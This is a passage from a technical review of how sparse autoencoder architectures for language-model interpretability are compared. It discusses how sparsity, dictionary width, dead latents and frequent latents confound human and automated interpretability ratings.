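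Even with the right L0, an SAE may not recover the true concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test with 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, so their directions overlapped heavily. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both equal to the true values. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. (A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself.) TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of the concepts in one version of the data. The 50 concepts in *Sparse but Wrong* were much easier to separate because they had 100 dimensions and didn't overlap. It is unknown how many concepts real language models represent per dimension, so it is hard to tell which experiment resembles them more.

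### Why a low L0 can still earn good ratings

Interpretability scores tend to fall as L0 rises, which is surprising if most SAEs have too low an L0. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, evaluated more than 200 SAEs on eight measures and found that a lower L0 often improved automated interpretability scores.

The two findings are compatible because the measures depend on different kinds of error. A latent for poetry can fire on text that isn't poetry, which lowers its precision, or fail to fire on text that is, which lowers its recall. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) measured both on artificial data with 16,384 concepts, some correlated or arranged in hierarchies. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, recall improved and precision fell.

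Raters see only passages on which a latent fires, so they notice false alarms but not misses. Suppose 100 tokens are about poetry. At a low L0, the poetry latent fires on 30 tokens, all of them about poetry. At a higher L0, it fires on 100 tokens, 80 of them about poetry. A rater will find the low-L0 latent clearer, since every passage fits. The high-L0 latent will score higher on a test of detecting poetry, because it finds 80% of the poetry tokens instead of 30%.

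Automated scoring that mixes in random passages also rarely detects the cases a latent misses, because a random passage seldom contains one. Blending of concepts can go unnoticed too, because a strict sparsity limit lets a latent fire only where it is among the strongest, and those passages may look consistent even if its direction contains traces of other concepts. A high share of Yes ratings at a low L0 is therefore good evidence that people can explain the passages on which the latents fire, but much weaker evidence that each latent captures one whole concept.

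### Architectures respond differently to the same change

A change in L0 can affect one architecture's interpretability more than another's. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) compares automated interpretability scores at an L0 of 32 and 128. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs tended to score lower at 128. A hierarchical SAE, trained once to reconstruct at every L0 up to 128, scored almost the same at both. The measured gap between the hierarchical SAE and the other two therefore depends on whether they are compared at 32 or 128.

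The ranking of the architectures can change too. In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight measures at an L0 between 40 and 200, but often lost their lead above 200. ReLU SAEs did worse than other designs on most measures, but those with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best results on sparse probing with a single latent. Reconstruction quality differed clearly between architectures below an L0 of 100, but was about the same for most of them between 100 and 500. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing a new method at several L0 values between 20 and 200, because many of their measures vary with sparsity.

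*Sparse but Wrong* suggests one mechanism behind such reversals. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. They trained the JumpReLU SAEs with Anthropic's January 2025 method, which adjusts the thresholds together with the other weights. The two architectures were about equally good at sparse probing at a low L0, but the JumpReLU SAEs were much better at a high L0.

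The researchers suspect that the thresholds explain the difference. Lowering BatchTopK's shared threshold to reach a high L0 makes every latent fire more easily, including those that already fired often enough. In a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750, most latents appeared cleaner than at an L0 of 200, but a minority responded strongly to arbitrary text. This could be because 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

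JumpReLU SAEs may avoid this by keeping each threshold near the right point. On the artificial data, a wide range of penalty coefficients produced an L0 close to the true value, as though training had settled there. In Gemma-2-2b, the thresholds also became more varied as L0 rose. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the two architectures also have different training losses. No one rated these latents, so it is unclear whether people would notice the difference.

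The human JumpReLU study can't show whether this explanation is right, because its L0 targets of 20, 75 and 150 are all in the range where the explanation predicts little difference. It also used a larger language model, the original JumpReLU training method, and TopK instead of BatchTopK. Its finding of similar ratings may well be right at those sparsity levels and still not hold at an L0 of 500.

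### How pooled ratings can mislead

Pooling ratings across sparsity levels can make two architectures look different when they are not. In the illustrative example below, architectures A and B have the same share of interpretable latents at each level of L0. Raters score 100 latents from each architecture, but most of A's come from its sparsest SAE and most of B's from its least sparse.

| L0 | Interpretable share, A and B | Latents rated from A | Latents rated from B |
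|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 60 | 10 |
| 75 | 65% | 30 | 30 |
| 150 | 50% | 10 | 60 |
| **Pooled result** | | **72.5%** | **57.5%** |

A appears to be 15 points better, but the whole gap comes from the sampling. If B were 5 points better at every sparsity level, with shares of 85%, 70% and 55%, its pooled result would rise to 62.5%. That is still 10 points below A's, so the pooled comparison would favor the worse architecture. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

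Rating the same number of latents at each level removes the problem. With equal numbers, A and B both score 65% in the original example, and B scores 70% when it is 5 points better. The JumpReLU study rated equal numbers, so its totals should not have this distortion as long as the SAEs were close to their targets. We can't tell whether the Gated study's totals have it, because the L0 of its rated SAEs is unknown.

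Equal numbers do not help if the architectures respond differently to L0. Suppose A's shares are again 80%, 65% and 50%, while B's are 70%, 65% and 60%. Both average 65%, so the pooled result shows no difference, although A is 10 points better at an L0 of 20 and B is 10 points better at 150. Only a separate comparison at each level would show this.

### Equal sparsity or equal fidelity

Researchers can reasonably compare SAEs at equal L0 or at equal reconstruction fidelity. The two comparisons differ because one architecture usually reconstructs activations better than another at the same L0. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) made both comparisons in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* and got different results.

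The researchers compared two ways of training a ReLU SAE on GPT-2 small, an early language model. The standard SAE, which they call local, learns to reconstruct the activation at its own layer. The end-to-end SAE learns to preserve the language model's predictions. During training, the researchers replace the activation with the SAE's output, run the rest of the language model and penalise any change in its predictions. An end-to-end SAE can therefore ignore parts of the activation that don't affect those predictions. The version they scored also had to keep the activations in later layers close to their original values.

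The researchers gave about 200 randomly chosen latents from each SAE an automated interpretability score. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the explanations from five of each latent's strongest examples, and GPT-3.5 Turbo made the predictions on 20 strongly activating examples. In the table, "loss rise" is the increase in the language model's prediction loss with the SAE in place. A positive difference means the end-to-end latents scored higher.

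| Matched on | Layer | Local SAE: L0 | Local SAE: loss rise | End-to-end SAE: L0 | End-to-end SAE: loss rise | Difference in score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 18.4 | 0.101 | 17.9 | 0.039 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| L0 | 6 | 42.8 | 0.228 | 36.8 | 0.124 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) |
| L0 | 10 | 74.9 | 0.202 | 70.2 | 0.144 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) |
| Loss rise | 2 | 73.5 | 0.016 | 36.2 | 0.015 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
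| Loss rise | 6 | 69.4 | 0.144 | 36.8 | 0.124 | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| Loss rise | 10 | 162.7 | 0.122 | 70.2 | 0.144 | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

At similar L0, no layer showed a detectable difference. At a similar loss rise, the end-to-end latents scored higher in layer 2 (p = 0.0057) and layer 6 (p = 0.00044). Both p-values stay below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for all six comparisons.

Layer 6 is the clearest case because both comparisons use the same end-to-end SAE and change only the local one. The local SAE with an L0 of 42.8 scored about as well as the end-to-end SAE but damaged the language model's predictions almost twice as much. To bring the damage down to a similar level, the researchers had to use a local SAE with an L0 of 69.4, and its latents scored 0.10 lower than the end-to-end ones.

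Both answers are right because they address different questions. If someone can inspect only 40 latents per token, the comparison at equal L0 gives no sign that end-to-end latents will be harder to understand, and the end-to-end SAE also preserves more of the model's behaviour. If someone instead needs an SAE that preserves a given amount of that behaviour, the end-to-end kind has clearer latents in layers 2 and 6, because it needs fewer active latents to preserve that much. Greater efficiency can thus show up as better fidelity or as clearer latents, depending on what the researcher holds fixed.

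In layer 10, the local SAE needed an L0 of 162.7, more than twice the end-to-end SAE's, to reach a similar rise in loss, yet the two scored about the same on interpretability. A higher L0 seems to have reduced interpretability in layer 6 but not in layer 10. Researchers can't use results at equal L0 to predict results at equal fidelity unless they know how interpretability scores vary with L0 in the layer they are studying.

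This matters for the JumpReLU study, which matched L0. Had it matched fidelity instead, its JumpReLU SAEs could have been sparser than the Gated ones. They might then have been rated higher than the Gated SAEs, if their ratings improve with sparsity. If the ratings respond to sparsity as the scores did in layer 10, there would still have been no difference.

Adjusting for fidelity can bias a comparison, because fidelity is an outcome of training. But the researchers equalised it by choosing SAEs with different sparsity penalties and then sampled latents at random from each, so each result describes an SAE that someone could use. The result at equal fidelity does not measure the effect of the architecture at a fixed L0.

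Comparing dictionaries at equal fidelity also has a drawback when researchers measure fidelity by squared error. In the artificial data with 50 concepts, the correct dictionary reconstructed activations worse than the blended one at an L0 of 5. Because its latents are purer, it would need more of them per token to match the blended dictionary's error, and so would look less efficient. Braun and colleagues matched on prediction loss instead, which is closer to what most users care about but may have the same problem.

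### What an equal average can hide

Two SAEs with the same L0 can still distribute active latents differently across tokens, because only TopK fixes how many are active on each token. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), TopK in effect sets a separate sparsity penalty for each input, while BatchTopK applies one penalty to the whole batch.

The difference matters because some tokens carry much more information than others. In a BatchTopK SAE with an average of 32 active latents per token, Bussmann and colleagues found a cluster of inputs with very few active latents, which came from the marker that opens each text. The marker carries almost no information about the text, but a TopK SAE would still activate 32 latents for it.

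Suppose that half of all tokens contain 10 concepts and half contain 90. A TopK SAE with $K=50$ has 40 latents too many on the simple tokens and 40 too few on the complex ones. A JumpReLU SAE with the same average L0 could in principle use 10 on the simple tokens and 90 on the complex ones. Both would have an L0 of 50, but the TopK SAE would have the problems of both a high and a low L0. Some of the passages shown to raters could come from simple tokens on which a latent fired only because TopK requires 50 active latents.

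L0 also ignores how strongly a latent fires, so an activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 10. This particularly affects ReLU SAEs, which have no threshold above zero to remove faint activations. In the earlier toy case with eight latents and two tokens, the ReLU rule produced seven activations, for an L0 of 3.5. Three of the seven had a strength of 0.3 or less. They made up 43% of the count but only 11% of the total activation, and without them the L0 would be 2.

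A ReLU SAE and a JumpReLU SAE with the same L0 may therefore have quite different numbers of latents that contribute much to the reconstruction. The faint activations may still be meaningful. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that weak but genuine activations were hard to distinguish from interference between overlapping concepts. It is easy to check how much faint activations inflate a ReLU SAE's L0 by recounting only the activations above a small cut-off. The comparison between local and end-to-end SAEs is less vulnerable to this problem because both use ReLU.

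## How dictionary width, training budget and dead latents change the comparison

Two SAEs with the same L0 can divide a language model's concepts differently if one has more latents than the other. A small dictionary might have one latent for French text, while a large one has separate latents for French recipes, French legal notices and French poetry. If raters prefer the narrower latents, the wider SAE will score better whatever its architecture. SAEs of equal width can also differ in how many latents they use, because an SAE can leave a large share of them unused, depending on how researchers trained it.

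### Merging, splitting and absorption

An SAE with fewer latents than the language model has concepts must leave some concepts out or merge them. In the earlier example, the SAE tilted its French latent towards poetry because only one latent could fire per token. Training causes the same tilt if the dictionary contains only one latent, and a higher L0 would not help because there is no poetry latent to activate. Researchers call this merging of correlated concepts in a narrow dictionary "feature hedging". It probably explains why some blending remained even at the best L0 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE 25 latents for 50 concepts.

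A hedged latent can be easy to explain. The tilted French latent would fire at 0.83 on French prose and 1.39 on French poetry. A rater who saw only its strongest examples would conclude that it detects French poetry and answer Yes, while one who saw the full range would conclude that it detects French and probably also answer Yes. Neither explanation mentions that the latent adds a little poetry to the reconstruction of every French text.

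Wide dictionaries have enough latents to divide a concept into parts, which researchers call splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a latent that fires on some apostrophes and nothing else. Removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s", as in "let's". Other latents fired on the apostrophes in words such as "I'll" and "don't".

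Splitting produces a set of narrower latents, while absorption leaves a general latent that fails to fire on an arbitrary subset of the inputs it should cover. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of an SAE with one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short", but the SAE can activate only the second if it builds "starts with S" into that latent. This can happen whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal" or "India" implies "Asia".

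Training favours absorption because it lowers the sparsity penalty without making reconstruction worse. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular unit vectors $s$ and $h$, and the word "short" has the activation vector $s+h$. Two separate latents reconstruct it exactly, with an L0 of 2 and a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing along $s+h$ also reconstructs it exactly, with an L0 of 1 and an activation of $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$. The penalty is therefore lower whether it counts active latents or adds up their activations.

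The encoder can easily produce the gap by having the general latent read the direction $s-h$. The latent's pre-activation is then 1 on other words that start with S and $1-1=0$ on "short".

### How an absorbed latent gets a Yes

As an illustration, suppose a sample of text contains 1,000 words starting with S. In a narrow dictionary, one latent fires on all of them and also, by mistake, on 60 words such as "city" that start with the same sound. In a wide dictionary, separate latents for "she", "said", "so" and "some" have absorbed 600 of these words, and the general latent fires only on the remaining 400.

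A rater looking at the wide dictionary's general latent sees highlighted words such as "silver", "Saturday" and "sister". Every example fits, so the rater writes "words that start with S" and answers Yes, although the latent doesn't fire on 60% of those words. The latents for "she", "said", "so" and "some" are even easier to explain and also get a Yes. The narrow dictionary's latent detects the concept far better, but a strict rater who notices "city" among its examples might answer Maybe.

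Words starting with S are common, so a careful rater could notice an unhighlighted "she" a few words away from a highlighted "silver". But if a latent for mammals failed to activate on pigs, the rater would never see most of the passages about pigs.

Karvonen and colleagues can measure absorption because they test a concept with known correct answers, a word's first letter. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the letter from the full activation vector. They then find the single latent that best recognises it and, to allow for splitting, add further latents only if each one clearly improves the result. Next, they look for words that the probe classifies correctly but the chosen latents miss. They count such a word as absorbed if another latent fires on it and supplies at least 40% of the activation along the probe's direction.

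### What happens to scores as dictionaries grow

Studies of width seem to contradict one another. Cunningham and colleagues found similar interpretability at every dictionary size, but scores rose with width in *CE-Bench* and in Karvonen and colleagues' automated interpretability tests. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) found that latents in wider SAEs more often fail to fire on text similar to the examples that activate them. In image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) found that moderate widths worked best overall.

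| Study | Widths | L0 across widths | What the score measures | Result as width increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 256 to 4,096 | Free to vary, with the same L1 coefficient | How well an explanation predicts activations | Little change |
| *CE-Bench* | 4,000 to 65,000 | Not shown to be constant | How strongly the most responsive latents react to contrasting stories | Higher |
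| Karvonen and colleagues | 4,000 to 65,000 | Varied at each width | How well an explanation predicts activations, and separately absorption | Higher interpretability score, more absorption in most architectures |
| Tian and colleagues | 65,000 to 1 million, and 4,000 to 65,000 | Similar ranges in the first set, close to 80 in the second | Share of similar new texts on which a latent fires | Lower |
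| Klotz and colleagues | 128 to 4,096 | 32, except in JumpReLU SAEs | Match with human labels, and response to edited images | Usually best at moderate widths |

Most of the disagreement comes from what the scores measure. Suppose a narrow dictionary has one latent for all apostrophes, while a wide one has three latents that cover 50%, 30% and 20% of them. All three are easy to explain, so a test based on explanations would not score the wide dictionary lower. A test that looks for the single latent that best matches the label "apostrophe" would find one that misses half the cases. The sensitivity test would give all three latents full marks because it compares each one with its own examples, not with a label. It can detect absorption, however, because absorption stops a latent from firing on some texts that look just like its examples.

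When Karvonen and colleagues first released their benchmark in December 2024, automated interpretability scores clearly improved with dictionary width, while absorption got worse. Someone who looked only at the interpretability scores would have recommended the widest dictionary available.

Cunningham and colleagues found stable scores across dictionary widths, but this is limited evidence that width has no effect. They used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and their widest dictionary was about as large as the narrowest in *CE-Bench*. They kept the L1 coefficient fixed, so L0 could change with width. They also trained every size on the same 20 million activation vectors, although they note that larger dictionaries take longer to converge. A less suitable L0 or incomplete training could have offset any benefit of width.

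*CE-Bench* has the opposite problem, because its score may favour wide SAEs for reasons unrelated to interpretability. The benchmark feeds a language model pairs of stories that treat the same subject in opposite ways. One part of the score is the largest difference in any latent's activity between the two stories, and another is any latent's largest departure from its usual activity. A wider dictionary has more chances to produce an extreme value. Similarly, the highest of 4,096 random draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.6, and the highest of 65,536 averages about 4.3.

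*CE-Bench* then subtracts a penalty based on a measure of sparsity. This measure was lowest in the widest SAEs, but the paper does not define it. If it is L0, the widest SAEs were also the sparsest, so the comparison varies both width and sparsity. If it is the share of latents that fire, it falls automatically as width grows. The researchers also chose the penalty's size to make their scores agree as closely as possible with those of Karvonen and colleagues. The two studies therefore don't provide independent evidence that width improves interpretability.

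Tian and colleagues controlled L0 better. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages on which it fires and had a language model write 10 new ones with the same properties. They gave it no description of the latent, so a poor explanation could not affect the result. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. In JumpReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94, depending on L0. With a million latents, it was between 0.85 and 0.87. These ranges don't overlap, and both sets of SAEs had L0 values between about 20 and 200, so a difference in sparsity is unlikely to explain the decline. The decline remained when the researchers reweighted the latents to equalise activation frequency.

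They found the same pattern in seven architectures at an L0 close to 80, including Matryoshka SAEs, which other researchers had designed to work better with large dictionaries.

Most of the failures behind low sensitivity are due to the latents rather than to unsuitable passages written by the language model. Human annotators judged 62 generated passages that had failed to activate latents with high interpretability scores, mixed with real examples and unrelated text. They rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated the latent.

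An interpretability score is a weak predictor of this kind of failure. In an SAE with a million latents, the correlation between sensitivity and automated interpretability was 0.24. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

Klotz and colleagues compared latents with concepts that people had already labelled in photographs, so nobody rated the latents. For each label, such as a bird's striped breast, they selected up to three latents that together best matched the labelled images. They also used an image generator to change one attribute of an image at a time, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off as expected. On bird photographs encoded with CLIP, a widely used image model, BatchTopK matched the labels best with a dictionary of 512 latents, and Matryoshka with 256. TopK's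 match kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but its response to the edited images peaked at a smaller width and then fell sharply.

JumpReLU was an exception, as its match with the bird labels was best at the largest width and its response to the edits stayed roughly level. Another exception came from a second image model, DINOv2, where Matryoshka SAEs responded best to the edited birds at the largest widths.

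The best width in this study depends partly on the labels and the data set. A latent that detects a finer distinction than any label will match the labels poorly, even if a person would find it clear, and the researchers acknowledge that the match is limited by how detailed the annotations are. On the bird photographs, the reconstruction error of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs increased with width, which the researchers interpret as overfitting. An SAE trained on billions of tokens of text is less likely to overfit, so the width that counts as "moderate" in this study is little guide to the right width for a language model.

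The study also corrected for the advantage of having more latents to choose from. The raw match improved with width even in an SAE with random weights, so the researchers subtracted that SAE's score from the score of each trained SAE. *CE-Bench* did not make this correction.

The most important result for comparing architectures is that width can change their ranking. Karvonen and colleagues found that the advantages of Matryoshka SAEs were clearest at 65,000 latents and might shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries. In the bird study, TopK matched the labels better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka only at large widths. Equalising width removes it as a confounder, but the result applies only to the width tested.

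### Equal compute makes the widths unequal

Equalising width becomes harder when one architecture costs more to train. A Gated SAE has to run its decoder twice on every training step, once for the main reconstruction and once for the auxiliary one that trains the gate. If the encoder and decoder cost the same to run, a ReLU SAE needs two passes per step and a Gated SAE three, which is 50% more. The compute for a whole training run is roughly

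$$C\;\propto\;a\times M\times T$$

where $M$ is the width, $T$ is the number of training tokens, and $a$ is 2 for a ReLU SAE and 3 for a Gated one. Because $a$ differs, the two architectures cannot have the same width, the same number of tokens and the same compute all at once.

The table lists the options for a ReLU baseline to compare with a Gated SAE that has 131,072 latents and is trained on 1.2 billion tokens, roughly the values in the Gated study for Gemma-7B.

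| Held equal | ReLU latents | ReLU training tokens | ReLU compute, relative to Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width and tokens | 131,072 | 1.2 billion | 67% |
| Compute and tokens | 196,608 | 1.2 billion | 100% |
| Compute and width | 131,072 | 1.8 billion | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the second option. This was a cautious choice for their reconstruction benchmarks, because a wider SAE usually reconstructs activations better. The extra latents helped the baseline, and the Gated SAEs still outperformed it. They may even have given the baseline more help than it needed. They note that total training time usually rises by much less than 50%, because much of it is spent generating the language model's activations or reading them from disk.

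The same choice is not cautious in a rating study. Extra latents might raise the baseline's ratings if narrower latents affect people's ratings as they affect the automated scores, or lower them if, for example, the extra latents are obscure.

The effect of a 50% increase in width may well be small. Average sensitivity fell by about 0.07 over the four doublings from 65,000 latents to a million. If it fell by the same amount with each doubling, a 50% increase, or about 0.6 of a doubling, would lower it by about 0.01. Width could affect human ratings more than it affects sensitivity, and none of the five studies measured its effect on ratings. But that increase seems unlikely to explain much of the 0.40-point advantage that raters gave Gated latents at MLP outputs.

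The best option depends on the purpose of the comparison. Researchers should equalise compute if they want to know how well each architecture performs on a fixed computing budget. If they want to know whether a gate produces clearer latents than a plain ReLU, they should equalise width and training tokens and accept the difference in compute.

After the same number of training tokens, one architecture's scores may be closer to levelling off than the other's. Karvonen and colleagues saved SAEs at several points during training and found that automated interpretability scores rose throughout, on average. TopK SAEs needed fewer tokens than ReLU SAEs to reach a given score. If the ReLU SAEs eventually caught up, an early comparison would favour TopK more than a later one. Absorption also increases with training, so a longer run can improve a latent's interpretability score while making it miss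 more instances of the feature it detects. Plotting scores against training tokens would show whether both architectures had levelled off, although the number of tokens this takes varies between measures.

### When better training reverses the result

Karvonen and colleagues withdrew one of their conclusions about architecture after they improved their training. In December 2024, they had reported less absorption in ReLU SAEs than in the newer TopK and JumpReLU designs. They warned that the field had adopted the newer designs for their better reconstruction and had apparently made absorption worse without noticing.

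They acknowledged at the time that their ReLU SAEs had many dead latents and that the JumpReLU SAEs, which came from another group, had trained for much longer. For the March 2025 version, they trained all the architectures themselves with standardised settings and replaced the original ReLU recipe, from *Towards Monosemanticity*, with one that Anthropic had published in April 2024. ReLU SAEs now had the highest absorption of all the architectures.

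The researchers believe that dead latents caused the earlier result, which is consistent with how absorption works. A "short" latent that never fires can't absorb any cases from the "starts with S" latent, so the general latent still fires on them. An SAE with many dead latents behaves like a narrower one, and narrower SAEs have less absorption.

They based this explanation on inspecting the SAEs and did not test it with an experiment, and the new recipe could have affected absorption in other ways. A direct test would be to train a ReLU SAE with the new recipe but only as many latents as were alive in the old SAE. If dead latents were the whole cause, absorption should return to roughly its old level.

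The sensitivity study supports the revised ranking. Tian and colleagues tested the newer set of SAEs and found that the ReLU ones had the lowest sensitivity of the seven architectures on Gemma-2-2B and were among the lowest on Pythia-160M. They did not consider their data precise enough to rank the other architectures. Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity, so the two results are consistent, but they come from the same SAEs, and any flaw in how those SAEs were trained would affect both.

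This history also affects how far the Gated study's human ratings apply. Its ReLU baselines largely followed the recipe from *Towards Monosemanticity*, so the ratings compare Gated SAEs with ReLU SAEs as researchers trained them in early 2024. In some of the study's reconstruction benchmarks, an SAE with more active latents recovered less of the loss than a sparser one of the same kind, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training. If some of the rated SAEs had also trained badly, that could explain part of the difference between the architectures.

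### Dead latents change the pool that raters sample from

Dead latents can distort a rating study more directly, because raters never see them. The JumpReLU paper reports that about 40% of latents were dead at layer 20 in Gated SAEs trained with the original loss, so a dictionary of about 131,000 latents had only about 79,000 in use. Comparing it with another SAE of the same nominal width would have meant comparing dictionaries of different effective sizes.

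The ratings can be misleading if the dead latents would have been harder or easier to interpret than the rest. In a hypothetical case, two SAEs learn the same 60,000 latents, and people would answer Yes to 80% of them. SAE A also learns 40,000 latents that are harder to explain, and people would answer Yes to 55% of those, but the corresponding latents in SAE B are dead.

| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
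| Width | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Live latents | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Interpretable latents among the shared 60,000 | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| Interpretable latents among the other 40,000 | 22,000 | 0 |
| Share of live latents rated Yes | 70% | 80% |
| Interpretable latents in the whole dictionary | 70,000 | 48,000 |

SAE A contains everything that SAE B does plus 22,000 more interpretable latents, but it will score 10 points lower in a study that samples live latents. If the dead latents had been the ones people would have found easiest, the bias would have been reversed. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they compare quality of life among the survivors of two treatments, because a treatment that keeps more of the sickest patients alive can have a lower average.

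Researchers could equalise the number of live latents, for instance by widening SAE B until 100,000 of its latents fire. They could then compare the architectures with the same number of latents in use. But dead latents are an outcome of training, and an architecture's tendency to produce them may be one of its weaknesses, which this adjustment would hide. The wider SAE would also take more compute to train.

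Reporting the share of dead latents next to the ratings, with the threshold that defines them, is simpler. Multiplying the width by the live share and the share of Yes ratings estimates how many interpretable latents the dictionary contains (last row of the table). This estimate is also biased, because it rises when a dictionary splits one feature across several latents. For example, three latents that each cover some apostrophes add three to the estimate, where one latent covering them all would add one.

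Besides dead latents, a comparison may also leave out latents that fail other filters. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any latent whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments. One of their dictionaries for MLP activations had twice as many latents as the layer had neurons, but fewer than half of those latents were active enough to score, which left fewer scored latents than neurons.

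Filters may also affect some SAEs more than others. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that stopped firing when they shortened the passages to about 20 tokens, because a failure on new text would be hard to interpret. This removed 51% of latents from the JumpReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% from those with a million. The remaining latents may be simpler than average, and the widest SAEs had the most removed, so the true decline in sensitivity could be steeper than the measured one. The decline appeared with every cut-off they tried.

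The same filter also affected some architectures more than others. On Gemma-2-2B, where every SAE had a width of 65,000, it removed 25% of the latents from p-anneal SAEs and 50% from Matryoshka SAEs. An average over the remaining latents therefore covers three quarters of the p-anneal dictionary but half of the Matryoshka dictionary.

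## How often latents fire and which latents get rated

Even when every live latent is eligible for rating, a random sample consists mostly of latents that rarely fire. A wide dictionary may have a hundred thousand of these and only a few dozen latents that fire on more than one token in ten. These frequent latents can account for a sizeable part of the SAE's activity, and their number differs between architectures. A typical rating study will probably include none of them.

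### Equal L0 and width fix only the average frequency

As in the earlier toy case, an SAE's activation frequencies add up to its L0, because counting activations by token or by latent gives the same total. At an L0 of 75, the average frequency is 0.057% in a dictionary of 131,072 latents and 0.46% in one of 16,384. SAEs with the same L0 and width have the same average frequency, but the spread around it can differ greatly.

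Anthropic's comparison of June 2024 included counts of the more frequent latents in four SAEs:

| SAE | L0 | Latents firing on over 1% of tokens | Latents firing on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $K=50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $K=20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The TopK SAE with an L0 of 20 had four times as many latents that fired on more than 1% of tokens as the standard SAE, although it used about half as many latents per token. An SAE's firing frequencies add up to its L0, which is 38 for the standard SAE. Its 13 latents above 1% could contribute at most 13 to that total, and the 347 latents between 0.1% and 1% could contribute at most 3.5. The remaining 21.5 or more must come from latents that fire on at most 0.1% of tokens, so the standard SAE must have at least 21,500 of them. The Gated SAE could get all of its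 activity from latents that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens.

In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues plotted histograms of activation frequency for three SAEs with an L0 of about 70. The JumpReLU and TopK SAEs each had a small, separate group of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. The Gated SAE had no such group, but it had more latents that fired on 1% to 10% of tokens. In residual-stream SAEs at other sparsity levels, JumpReLU SAEs had either about as many latents above 10% as TopK SAEs or fewer, and the share of these latents fell close to zero in the sparsest SAEs of both kinds.

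The two sources differ on how often Gated SAE latents fire. In Anthropic's Gated SAE, only eight latents fired more than 1% of the time, fewer than in the standard SAE, while the one in the JumpReLU paper had a noticeable group in that range. The two Gated SAEs differed in L0, language model and possibly training loss, any of which could explain the discrepancy. Firing frequencies vary between SAEs of the same architecture, so researchers need to measure them for the SAEs they compare.

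### What people find in very frequent latents

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that very frequent JumpReLU latents tend to be less interpretable than others, but that they become more interpretable in sparser SAEs. Anthropic's team had seen the same pattern in TopK SAEs. With $K=100$, dozens of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, and most of these seemed uninterpretable. The team also inspected the most frequent latents in a sparser SAE, with $K=20$ and about 256,000 latents, and did not find them pathological. They advised training sparser SAEs. Neither group published a count of Yes and No ratings for frequent latents, so the size of the difference is unknown.

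A latent that people cannot explain may still represent something the language model uses. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that frequent latents tend to come in pairs with opposite directions, and that each pair reconstructs a particular direction in the residual stream. This makes sense because a latent's activation is normally zero or positive, so a quantity that can be negative or positive needs two latents. Suppose a language model represents how far through a sentence each token is. One latent could fire in the first half and its opposite in the second, each on about half of all tokens. The highlighted words would share only their position in the sentence, which a rater looking for a shared topic could easily miss.

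Sun and colleagues also removed the subspace spanned by the frequent latents from the activations and trained new SAEs on what was left. This suppressed new frequent latents, which should have reappeared in other directions if training produced them regardless of the data. The researchers also found that what frequent latents represent changes with depth, from text structure in the early layers to meaning in the middle layers and the model's upcoming output in the last layers.

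The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random starts learned the same subspace (the set of directions that the frequent latents can produce in combination) but not the same individual latents. People rate one latent at a time, so they may be judging an arbitrary direction within a meaningful subspace.

An architecture could therefore earn better ratings without representing the language model better. A reader of the post *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that a penalty on frequent latents might break up a dense subspace into latents that fire less often. Interpretability scores could then rise while the SAE moved further from the model's own features. Avoiding very frequent latents may also limit how accurately an SAE can reconstruct activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues think it plausible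 that Gated SAEs already reconstruct them about as well as an SAE without such latents can.

### Why a random sample misses them

Fewer than 0.06% of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens in any of the JumpReLU paper's SAEs, even those with the highest L0. In a dictionary of 131,072, that is at most about 79 latents. The study collected 135 ratings per architecture. If each rated latent has a 0.06% chance of being a very frequent one, the probability that the sample contains at least one is

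$$1-(1-0.0006)^{135}\approx 0.08$$

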